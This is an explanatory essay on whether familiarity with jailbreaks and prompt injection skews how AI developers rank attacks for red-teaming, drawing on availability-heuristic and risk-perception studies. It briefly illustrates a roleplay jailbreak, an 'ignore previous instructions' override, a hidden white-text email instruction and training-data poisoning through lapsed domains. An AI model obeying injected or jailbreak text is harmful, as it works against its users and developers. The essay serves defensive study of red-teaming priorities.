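# How familiarity with jailbreaks and prompt injection affects the priority AI developers give them in red-teaming

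## What is being ranked, and what would count as a distorted ranking

Red-teaming is the testing of a system by attacking it, to find failures before others do. Companies that build AI systems use it to learn whether an outsider could make a system leak data, follow a stranger's orders or produce something it should refuse. An AI system has more weak points than any team has time to probe, so every team ranks the possible attacks, even if it never writes the ranking down. Some attacks are famous, such as the jailbreaks that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, while others are familiar only to specialists. One body of psychological research implies that fame pushes an attack too high in the ranking, and another implies that fame pushes it too low.

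### Red-teaming and its scarce hours

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. In AI, the term now covers much more than simulated break-ins. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI teams for narrowing the exercise in practice to flaws in the model and neglecting the software, people and procedures around it.

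The testers may be crowdworkers, security professionals, domain experts or, increasingly, other AI systems. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The time limits they found ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They argue that the instructions given to testers limit which harms an exercise can reveal, so a team that leaves an attack out of its plan is unlikely to find it.

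Everyday red-teaming at companies can be less thorough than the published exercises. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. Eleven described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding is expensive and unwelcome. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Seventeen interviews in one country cannot show how common these conditions are, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a similar complaint that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources and restrict what they may attack.

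Automation has made red-team attacks much faster to run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent assembles and runs attacks from a stock of more than 45 strategies, and reports that even comprehensive assessments now take days instead of weeks. Developers still have to choose what to prioritize. New attacks keep appearing, so no catalogue is complete, and the automated scorers that decide whether an attack worked share the weaknesses of the models they grade. Someone still has to check the results and fix what is broken, and that work has not sped up as much.

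### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Suppose a school's homework helper is told never to write a whole essay. A pupil asks it to play a novelist whose hero reads aloud a finished essay on the Vikings, and the helper writes the essay.

A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction against the developer's intent. It is direct when the user types it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the server to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A language model taking the orders might comply, though a human server would refuse. An injection is indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or file. For example,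 a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line in white type telling the reader to end with a limerick. The summary may well end with a limerick, even though the user never saw the instruction.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel. NIST traces many security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separation.

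People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, partly because one message can be both. NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim, getting round restrictions on output, and an injection by its method, slipping untrusted text in among more trusted instructions. An attacker can use that method for that aim, as the pupil with the Viking essay arguably did. Other authorities draw the distinction differently or not at all. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, maintains the best-known list of risks to language-model applications, and an earlier edition of its entry *LLM01* gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. British government guidance, *AI Insights* (2026), separates the two by depth, with jailbreaks targeting the model's core safety mechanisms and injections manipulating its output through crafted prompts. Schneier and Raghavan count wrapping a forbidden request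 in a fictional story as prompt injection, though most specialists would call it a jailbreak. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", wrote of repeatedly seeing people use the term when they meant jailbreaking. Schulhoff, in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), describes a change of mind about the terms after experts argued on social media over whether an attack using invisible text was an injection at all.

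The distinction matters for a ranking because two developers who both put "prompt injection" at the top may mean different attacks, with different victims and different fixes. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the natural place to look for a fix is the model's training. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and much depends on what the application lets the model read and do.

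### What else competes for the hours

An attack class is a group of attacks that work the same way. Jailbreaks and prompt injections compete for testing time with at least five other problems, not all of which need an attacker.

- **Data poisoning.** An adversary plants material in a model's training data. NIST's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and that users corrupted in under a day. An attacker can also buy lapsed web domains that appear in a published training set and change what they contain.
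- **Model theft.** A thief may copy the files that hold the model's learned parameters, or send the model so many queries that the answers suffice to build an imitation.
- **Data leakage.** The system exposes confidential material, for instance when details that one customer typed in turn up in another customer's session.
- **Excessive permissions.** The developer has given the system more power than its job requires, such as the ability to delete documents that it only needs to read.
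- **Unreliable output.** The system produces false statements plausible enough for a person or another program to act on them.

All five appear, mostly under other names, in the ten categories of OWASP's 2026 list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). Model theft comes under "unbounded consumption", which covers uncontrolled use of a system. Jailbreaks have no category of their own, but the definition of prompt injection reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) is broad enough to include them. It covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

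The classes also overlap. An injected instruction can cause a data leak, and the size of the leak depends on the permissions the developer granted. Anyone who estimates losses by class has to decide which class such an incident belongs to, so that it is counted only once.

### Four kinds of familiarity

Calling a developer "familiar" with an attack can mean that the developer knows about it, has hands-on practice with it, has experienced harm from it, or has had uneventful exposure to it by running a vulnerable system for a long time without noticing any harm.

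A hypothetical developer, Ines, runs an assistant that reads and answers customers' emails for an insurance company. She knows a lot about jailbreaks, having read dozens of articles about them, and can explain five techniques. But she has no hands-on practice with them, and none has ever harmed her company. She can barely define indirect prompt injection, yet she has a lot of uneventful exposure to it. For eighteen months, her assistant has read messages from strangers, any of which could have carried a hidden instruction, and she has noticed nothing wrong.

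Which attack Ines is more familiar with depends on what kind of familiarity we mean. Her eighteen quiet months are also ambiguous. They may mean that nobody attacked, that the attacks failed, or that one succeeded and left no trace she knew to look for.

Experience with a related attack is a further complication, because it can be mistaken for experience with prompt injection. SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and NIST likens the flaw behind it to the one behind prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on this comparison. Its author had noticed that many colleagues with web security experience misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was conceptually the same as SQL injection.

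### Warranted priority

Perceived priority is the rank or importance a person gives an attack class when deciding what to test. To call that rank too high or too low, one needs something to compare it with. Warranted priority is the rank the class would get if testing time went where it prevents the most expected harm:

*warranted priority = expected yearly loss × share of that loss that the next block of testing would remove*

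Expected yearly loss is the harm the attack class would cause in an average year, with each possible incident weighted by its probability. It should include harm to users and bystanders; a company that counts only its own losses will get a different ranking. The share of this loss that red-teaming removes depends on whether testers find something new, whether engineers can fix it, and whether attackers move to a similar weakness after the fix.

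Take a team with 100 hours to spend and two candidates. The figures are invented.

| | Familiar class | Less familiar class |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Share removed by the next 100 hours | 2% | 15% |
| Loss prevented | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Although the familiar class is two and a half times as dangerous, the team should spend its 100 hours on the other class, where they prevent three times as much loss. With these shares, the hours would prevent equal loss in either class only if the familiar class were seven and a half times as dangerous (15 divided by 2), with an expected loss of $3,000,000.

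So a developer can be right that a class is the most dangerous but wrong to test it first. Asking security staff to name the biggest threat helps fill in the first row of the table, but a testing plan needs the last row, and it is easy to infer one from the other. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, advise red teams to estimate, before they begin, what each part of an AI system is worth and how likely attackers are to exploit it. That is good advice for estimating the expected loss, but it doesn't cover how much of that loss another week of testing would remove.

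Some famous attacks could reasonably receive a small share of red-teaming effort. Earlier testers have often already found the easy failures. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems also have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out; researchers have studied doctored images that fool image classifiers for over a decade, with little progress on making the classifiers robust. On prompt injection, the news site The Record quotes the British agency's view that the best one can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks. A red team that finds its fortieth working injection may teach its employer very little, and the employer may gain more from redesigning the system. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences and to restrict what the model can do when that happens.

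An attack does not deserve priority just because it is obscure. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals for defending AI systems against hidden sabotage, expresses uncertainty about how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns. If nobody knows how to run the test, 100 hours of red-teaming may remove almost none of the expected loss, however large it is. The money might then do more good if spent on research into how to test.

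The share of expected loss that further testing would remove also changes as the work proceeds. Suppose the first 100 hours on the less familiar class reduce its expected loss to $340,000, and a second 100 hours would remove only 4% of that, or $13,600. Work on the familiar class would prevent $20,000, so it should go next. A correct ranking can therefore become wrong even if nobody misjudged anything.

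A ranking is distorted when the perceived priority of a class differs from its warranted priority. The class is inflated if its perceived priority is too high and deflated if it is too low. Such a gap doesn't by itself show that familiarity is to blame, because familiarity can also change the warranted priority. A team with long hands-on practice in jailbreaks may get more out of each hour spent on them, and would be right to take that into account. Familiarity distorts the ranking only when it moves the ranking by more than it moves the harm that testing can prevent.

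Research on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, predicts that developers will overrate well-known attacks. Research on risk perception predicts that they will underrate them, because hazards that seem new and poorly understood tend to cause more alarm than known ones. Research on people who have lived with a hazard for a long time without harm also predicts underrating.

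Ren and colleagues heard that familiarity drew testers towards an attack in one workplace and gave them a reason to skip it in another. One participant said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model lean towards bugs connected with that training and become less creative. Another recalled a manager who told the team to use its imagination because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. The interviews contain no estimate of the harm from either choice, and no published study appears to have measured how exposure to jailbreaks or injections changes the order in which red teams test for attacks. The case that familiarity raises or lowers an attack's priority therefore rests largely on inference from other hazards and professions.

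## How easy recall raises judged risk

Suppose someone asks Ines, who runs an insurance company's email assistant, whether assistants like hers more often face jailbreaks by customers or hidden instructions in the messages they read. She has no count of either, but she can still answer using the availability heuristic. She searches her memory for cases of each and judges how common they are by how easily they come to mind or how many she recalls. She has read a lot about jailbreaks, so she thinks of several at once, but she struggles to think of a single hidden instruction. She therefore answers that jailbreaks are more common.

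In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the heuristic of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They considered it a generally useful guide because people find frequent events easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples easy to recall.

People can sense how easily examples would come to mind without finishing the search for them. In one experiment, 42 students looked at grids of nine letters. For each grid, half the students had seven seconds to guess how many words they could build from it in two minutes, and the other half built the words. Across sixteen grids, the average guess correlated 0.96 with the average number of words built, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So Ines could sense that jailbreaks would come to mind easily without recalling any particular one.

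### Letters, grids and famous names

In the best-known of their experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. A typical text actually has twice as many words with K in third place as in first. Words that begin with K, such as "kitchen", are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". Paying people for accuracy did not change the result.

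A second experiment involved no memories. People saw two patterns of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row, so the first pattern has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths and the second has 2⁹ = 512. Of 54 people, 46 thought the first had more, and the median estimates were 40 paths for the first and 18 for the second. According to the two psychologists, one reason is that the paths in the first pattern are shorter and easier to picture.

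The experiment closest to the question about famous attacks used the names of famous people. Volunteers listened to a list of 39 names, of which 19 belonged to very famous people of one sex (Elizabeth Taylor, for example) and 20 to less famous people of the other. Those who then tried to write down the names remembered on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 people had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Fame made the smaller group seem larger, but the groups were almost the same size, so the result is weaker evidence about a case where one attack is a hundred times as common as another.

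### Causes of death and the newspapers

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to real causes of death. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group, 106 pairs of causes and asked which in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many.

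When other students estimated yearly deaths directly, they generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave some causes higher estimates than others of similar frequency. Their estimates were too high for tornadoes, floods and homicide and too low for asthma, diabetes and strokes, which the researchers attributed partly to how sensational the first group was. The students' average estimates still correlated about 0.9 with the real figures, though a high correlation is easier to achieve when the most common cause kills over a million times as many people as the rarest.

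Newspapers may help make sensational deaths easy to recall. Combs and Slovic (1979) examined two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months for a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicides, and those articles were more than twice as long. The number of deaths a paper reported from a cause correlated about 0.70 with the number people estimated. After the researchers controlled for the real death rates, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers.

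Slovic and colleagues warn against concluding that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may also print what readers already consider important. The coverage is still slanted. In a recent comparison by Our World in Data, heart disease accounted for 29% of American deaths but 2.8% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death. CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog* reports that the researcher Calvin Isch similarly found that newspapers give too much space to sensational risks and too little to chronic disease.

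Warning people about the bias did not correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that publicity and memorable details distort such estimates, and asked them to avoid this. These students judged 31 pairs, most of which earlier students had got badly wrong. Of the three groups compared, the warned students were the most accurate on 10 pairs, a group given no warning on 12, and the earlier students on 9.

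### How many examples, or how easily they come

The third step of the heuristic is ambiguous. Ines might count the jailbreaks she remembers, or she might go by how easily they come to mind. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, point out that the original account fits both readings. The list of names cannot show which is right, because people recalled the famous names more easily and also recalled more of them.

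Schwarz and colleagues (1991) tested whether people's judgments depend more on how many examples they recall or on how easily they recall them. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, then rate their own assertiveness. Most people can recall six fairly easily but struggle to recall twelve. Those who described twelve rated themselves less assertive than those who described six, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of examples mattered most. Other participants recalled unassertive behaviour, and those who described twelve examples rated themselves more assertive than the people who had described twelve assertive acts. Participants seem to have inferred from the difficulty of finding examples that the description didn't fit them very well.

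The psychologist Craig Fox found the same pattern in course evaluations. Students who had to suggest ten improvements to a course rated it more favourably than students who had to suggest two.

This implies that experts may rate a risk lower when they are asked for more examples of it. A security consultant asked for two cases in which a prompt injection harmed a company may think of them at once. If asked for twelve, the consultant may get stuck after five and decide that the problem is rarer than it seemed, even though five cases are more evidence of danger than two. A manager who asks for many examples of the well-known attacks but only one or two of the obscure ones could therefore unintentionally bias a ranking towards the obscure ones.

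Ease of recall affects people's judgments more when they are uncertain. Vaughn (1999) asked students to list either three or eight ways of studying for an A. The difficulty of the task affected their predicted grades when they were uncertain, early in the term and about their hardest course, but not when they were confident. Similarly, a consultant with a reliable count of incidents would have little reason to judge risk by how easily examples come to mind. Few people have such a count for attacks on AI systems, so the effect is more plausible here than in a field like life insurance.

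Later research supports the effect but suggests that it is smaller, and its cause less certain, than it first appeared. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 263 studies of ease of retrieval and found a medium-sized average effect, of which up to a third might come from journals' preference for positive results. The feeling of ease explained only about a third to a half of the effect in the standard design. One possible explanation for the rest is the quality of the examples, since a person's twelfth example of assertiveness is probably less convincing than the second.

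Making people search harder can also improve their judgement. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a study by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff (1977) in which having people produce specific examples of a class before estimating its frequency partly reduced the availability bias. If an attack is overrated, the difficulty of the search and the extra care would both lower the estimate. But a feeling of difficulty would also lower the estimate for an attack that was already rated correctly.

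### Which memories people use

Critics have started with the most famous result, Tversky and Kahneman's letter study. All five letters in the study came from the eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first, so a general leaning towards first place would always count as an error. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters and directly measured how easily people recalled examples and how many they recalled. Neither measure predicted people's answers well. The answers followed the real frequencies but were less extreme, since people overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones. This could also explain the original result. Most consonants are more common in first place, so anyone whose estimate for K drifts towards the average consonant will lean towards first place, regardless of how easily they recall words with K in third place,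 such as "ask".

Hertwig and colleagues then tested three rival explanations of how people judge health risks. The first was that people count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. The second was fluency, or how easily the name of a risk comes to mind. The researchers measured fluency by how often German newspapers mentioned the risk and, in a second study, by how quickly participants recognised its name. The third was that people remember roughly accurate frequencies, but shifted towards the average. Fluency did best in only 3 of 14 comparisons. The other two explanations did best in 5 each and tied in the remaining one.

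The version of availability that did well was based on cases among people one knows. In the second study, however, it predicted choices for only 24% of the pairs, because participants often knew nobody with either disease. Within those pairs, it correctly predicted 78% of the choices between types of cancer, compared with about 70% for fluency and 63% for squeezed frequencies. Its lead over squeezed frequencies almost vanished for infectious diseases.

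The claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths has less support. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 American data along with two later studies of the same causes of death, the German one from 2005 and a Swiss one by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012). In all three, the media gave too much attention to dramatic causes, but people overestimated these causes only in the American data. When Pachur combined the studies, the evidence favoured no such bias in people's judgements by about seven to one. Cases from people's own social circles predicted their judgements in every study, whereas media coverage did so only in the American one.

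Pachur concludes that people do use examples that come to mind, but also consider where the examples came from. A person may remember a dozen murders from the news but discount them, knowing that newspapers report murders because they are unusual. The analysis compares people's ranking of the causes with the true ranking, so it can miss large errors that leave the ranking unchanged. But a list of priorities depends on the ranking, and the evidence that people rank famous hazards too high is much weaker than the bias's prominence in textbooks suggests.

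### What this predicts for attack classes

Applying this to AI is inference. Jailbreaks and direct injections have nearly all the features that make examples easy to recall. Anyone can try one in a minute, see the result on screen and share a screenshot. With data poisoning, months may pass between the planting of the text and the strange behaviour. A company may never find out that a rival has copied its model. Someone who judges frequency by ease of recall is therefore likely to overestimate jailbreaks and injections relative to poisoning and model theft. Indirect injections probably fall in between, because demonstrations of them are striking but their victims often notice nothing.

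The patterns of crosses suggest that this could happen even to a developer who never reads the news. A jailbreak can involve just one message and one bad answer. To picture poisoning through a lapsed web domain, one has to imagine somebody buying the domain and changing its pages, a developer collecting those pages and training a model on them, and the model later misbehaving in some particular way. Each step makes the attack harder to imagine, but some of them don't make it much less likely.

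Poisoning has one famous example, Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot Tay. Tay alone might make poisoning seem common if people judge by how easily they recall an example, but it should have little effect if they judge by how many examples they recall.

Familiarity could also affect how people classify an incident. Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of word pairs, some closely related (knife and fork) and some not (head and fork). People judged that the related pairs had occurred more often, although both kinds were equally frequent. If developers strongly associate chatbot failures with prompt injection, they may remember a data leak as an injection when the main cause was the chatbot's access to files it didn't need. The next person who tries to recall injections will then remember one more.

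Pachur's findings complicate the prediction. If people discount the news and rely on those they know, jailbreak headlines should matter less than what has happened to colleagues. But a red-teamer's colleagues are an unusual sample, because they produce jailbreaks for a living. Each success is a vivid case of the attack working, but it harmed nobody, whereas the cases people recalled in the mortality studies were actual deaths. For poisoning attacks, most developers probably know of no case among their colleagues, as with the diseases for which participants in Hertwig et al. could recall nobody. They may have little to rely on except headlines and demonstrations.

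The squeezed-frequency explanation predicts that developers will underestimate how much more common one attack is than another, but still rank the two correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company faces 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 10 poisoning attempts a year, an average of 505. If a developer's estimates move a tenth of the way towards that average, the amount Hertwig and colleagues assumed, they become 950.5 and 59.5. The true ratio of 100 to 1 shrinks to about 16 to 1, but jailbreaks still rank first. Only the availability explanation predicts that developers can judge the more famous attack to be more common when it is actually rarer. An experiment could test the two explanations by asking developers to compare pairs in which the less famous attack is known to be more common, if anyone had good enough records to choose the pairs.

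Developers may most underestimate the attacks that nobody mentions. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. For one group, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. If these students had allowed properly for what was missing, the share they gave to "all other problems" would have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. A threat list with ten entries on jailbreaks and injections and one line for "other" might have the same effect on a red team.

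The bias could also raise the judged risk of less famous attacks once people start talking about them. Slovic and colleagues argue that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when leading scientists publicly raised hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it as public alarm grew. A year of conference talks about poisoned training data might likewise make poisoning seem riskier.

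### From frequency to importance

All these predictions are about how often developers think an attack happens. Tversky and Kahneman limited their experiments to frequencies and to probabilities that reduce to frequencies. A developer choosing what to test ranks attacks by importance, which depends only partly on frequency.

An error about frequency may therefore leave the ranking unchanged. If jailbreaks harm a developer 50 times a year at a cost of $2,000 each, and poisoning harms it once in ten years at a cost of $2 million, the expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $200,000. If the fame of jailbreaks leads the developer to expect 75 a year, their estimated cost rises to $150,000, and poisoning still ranks first. Jailbreaks would rank first only if the developer expected more than 100 a year, which is twice the true number. Errors of that size are quite possible. In the 1978 study, where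 people judged how many times more common one cause of death was than another, the median student was wrong by an average factor of 22.5, although some of the true ratios were enormous.

Easy recall might also distort estimates of how much of the loss testing would remove. A team that finds a new jailbreak every day may feel that the work is going well, because it remembers the failures easily and does not see any harm the fixes prevent.

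How risky something feels may have other causes too. Pachur notes that the media could affect people's sense of risk without affecting their estimates of frequency, and that the evidence is mixed. One study found that differences in concern between Americans and Hungarians matched differences in news coverage, but another followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann asked participants how common and how risky each cause of death seemed. Feelings such as dread mattered more in their answers about risk than in those about frequency. A developer could believe that jailbreaks are far more common than poisoning and still worry more about poisoning.

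## Why known hazards often seem less risky

Ines may believe that customers try jailbreaks on her email assistant every week and still not worry much about them. Researchers in the psychometric paradigm try to explain such gaps by asking people to rate many hazards on many scales and finding which ratings go with a strong sense of risk. A popular summary of their findings is that people fear new hazards and stay calm about familiar ones. The prediction that developers will underrate well-known attacks rests on this summary, but the published ratings support only a weak version of it.

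### From ratings to a map

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) surveyed 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

1. People put the hazards in order of risk, give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others in proportion, so a hazard with a score of 20 is twice as risky.
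2. They rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, whether those exposed know the risk, whether science knows it, whether skill or care can avert it, whether it is new or old, whether it kills one person at a time or many, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
3. Researchers average each hazard's ratings. In 2013, nuclear power averaged 5.28 for dread and bicycles 1.61.
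4. Researchers look for scales that rise and fall together. In 2013, for example, the newer a hazard seemed, the less people thought those exposed to it knew about it, with a correlation of 0.86. A technique called factor analysis replaces such a cluster of scales with one underlying dimension.
5. Researchers plot the hazards on the resulting dimensions.

The nine scales reduced to two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and later studies added lack of control to this dimension. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed. Slovic's widely cited 1987 review in *Science* maps 81 hazards on the same two dimensions, based on 18 scales.

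In Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering rate as both dreaded and unknown. Microwave ovens are unknown but not dreaded, commercial aviation is dreaded but known, and bicycles are neither dreaded nor unknown. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as the original group had 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

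*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) reports that people judged X-rays to be less risky than nuclear power, though both involve radiation. They also judged X-rays to be more familiar, more voluntary, less catastrophic, less likely to kill and less dreaded. Any of these differences could explain the lower risk rating, so the comparison doesn't establish that familiarity reassures people.

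### Familiar hazards are not reliably rated safer

Correlations across 30 hazards are a better test than a comparison of two. Slovic and colleagues reported them for 95 laypeople: students, League members and their spouses, and members of a business club. Perceived risk correlated 0.71 with how likely a mishap was to be fatal and 0.68 with dread, but only 0.05 with familiarity. The two ratings of how well the risk was known each correlated 0.24 with perceived risk, which is a weak relationship in either direction.

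When this test is repeated on the newer averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published, perceived risk again correlates with dread, at about 0.67. But it also correlates, at about 0.65, with how well the people exposed know the risk, so better-known hazards seemed more dangerous. Participants put handguns and smoking among the best-known risks and gave them risk scores of 77 and 56. They rated the risks of food colouring as the least known, and it shared the lowest risk score, 17.

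The correlation between how well known a hazard is and how risky it seems falls to about 0.2 after controlling for how fatal a mishap would be. With 30 hazards, that is too small to distinguish from zero. Handguns, for example, are a well-known risk partly because they so obviously kill, so the original correlation doesn't show that knowing about a hazard makes people more afraid of it.

Treating the older correlations as weights gives a rough comparison of the two effects, but this is fair only if dread and familiarity are unrelated. A hazard two standard deviations more dreaded than average would then have a perceived risk about 1.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 for a hazard two standard deviations more familiar than average. If attacks on AI systems behave like these hazards, growing used to jailbreaks should affect their perceived risk far less than believing that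 they can or can't cause a disaster.

These scales also measure whether a risk is old and known to the people exposed to it, not Ines's own familiarity with it. Someone who has never skied can rate skiing as old and well known. Testing whether people who know a hazard better fear it less requires comparing people who judge the same hazard. When Slovic and colleagues did this, perceived risk had an average correlation of −0.09 with familiarity, again close to zero. Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and critic of the paradigm, reports that knowledge explains very little of the variation in the general public's perceived risk, and that even this small correlation vanishes when people rate their own knowledge. Experts do differ from the public, but Sjöberg suggests that some may have formed their view of a risk before choosing to study it.

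### What averaging hides

Sjöberg's best-known objection to the psychometric model applies to dread as much as to familiarity. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimates that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in unaveraged individual ratings. According to the abstract of *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, the use of averages creates a "statistical illusion" of explanatory power.

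Averaging ratings across people can make dread seem to explain much more of the variation in perceived risk than it does in individual ratings. As an invented example, suppose people share a view of how hazards differ in dread and in risk, and these two sets of differences match perfectly. Each person's two ratings also contain independent quirks, with the same variance as the shared differences. Half the variance in each rating is then shared, so individual ratings of dread and risk correlate 0.5, and dread explains 25% of the variance in risk. Averaging the ratings of 76 people changes nobody's opinion, but it cuts the variance of the quirks to 1/76. The correlation rises to 76/77, or 0.987, and dread explains 97% of the variance in the averaged risk ratings.

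In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) accept that averaging inflates the relationships. But they point out that most studies that avoided averaging also changed the question from why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles to why some people rate it as riskier than other people do. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the usual factors explain individuals' judgements better than researchers had thought.

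Agreement among participants can also hide a real effect. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. In the data that Slovic and colleagues reanalysed, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19 among people rating the same hazard. Gardner and colleagues (1982) recruited 367 people expected to disagree about nuclear power, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers, and found many of the relationships that earlier studies had found by comparing different hazards.

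A developer writing a testing plan is one person comparing several hazards, so the most relevant figure would come from individuals' ratings of many attacks. Averages from 76 people probably make a single developer's judgments look more predictable than they are.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, also disputes the common view that the public reacts badly to technology whenever it is new or dreaded. One of Sjöberg's arguments is that the usual scales are incomplete, since adding a factor for how unnatural a risk seems improved the model considerably. For developers, one missing scale might be embarrassment. A screenshot of a rude chatbot can worry a company a great deal even if people understand how it happened and don't dread it.

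### When novelty does matter

How worried people are by an accident seems to depend more on whether it reveals a new danger than on how many people it kills. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents, including a bus that skidded on ice, killing 27 people, and a nuclear reactor that partly melted down, killing one. The number of deaths predicted how much suffering the women attributed to an accident, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they thought society should put into preventing another. These depended more on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger. A meltdown suggests that the reactor's safety systems don't work, while a bus skidding on ice reveals little that people didn't already know.

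A second study asked 78 students how strongly an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning about each of 30 hazards. The strength of the warning correlated 0.71 with the unknown dimension, which includes newness, 0.58 with dread, and 0.92 with a combination of the two. The unknown dimension was therefore a better predictor than dread, the opposite of what one would expect from the ratings of overall risk.

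A team that has seen hundreds of jailbreaks may find the next one no more alarming than a bus accident on ice, but might rush to test for data poisoning after a single confirmed case. This could be sensible, because the hundredth jailbreak barely changes the estimate of expected loss, while the first poisoning might change it a lot. The team would be underrating jailbreaks only if it cut testing for them by more than the new information justified.

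How risky a hazard seems also doesn't reliably predict how much safer people want it made. In the 1978 study, the riskier a hazard seemed, the more people generally wanted it made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but, on average, considered the current risk about acceptable. So a developer could consider jailbreaks very risky and still see no reason to spend more time on them.

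### Ratings of online and AI hazards

Recent surveys of AI risks borrow from this tradition but mostly address other questions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a national survey by the Pew Research Center to sort American adults into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits. It assumes that AI is a typical example of a new hazard over which people feel little control. This assumption concerns AI as a whole, so it is little help in predicting how people would rate one attack against another.

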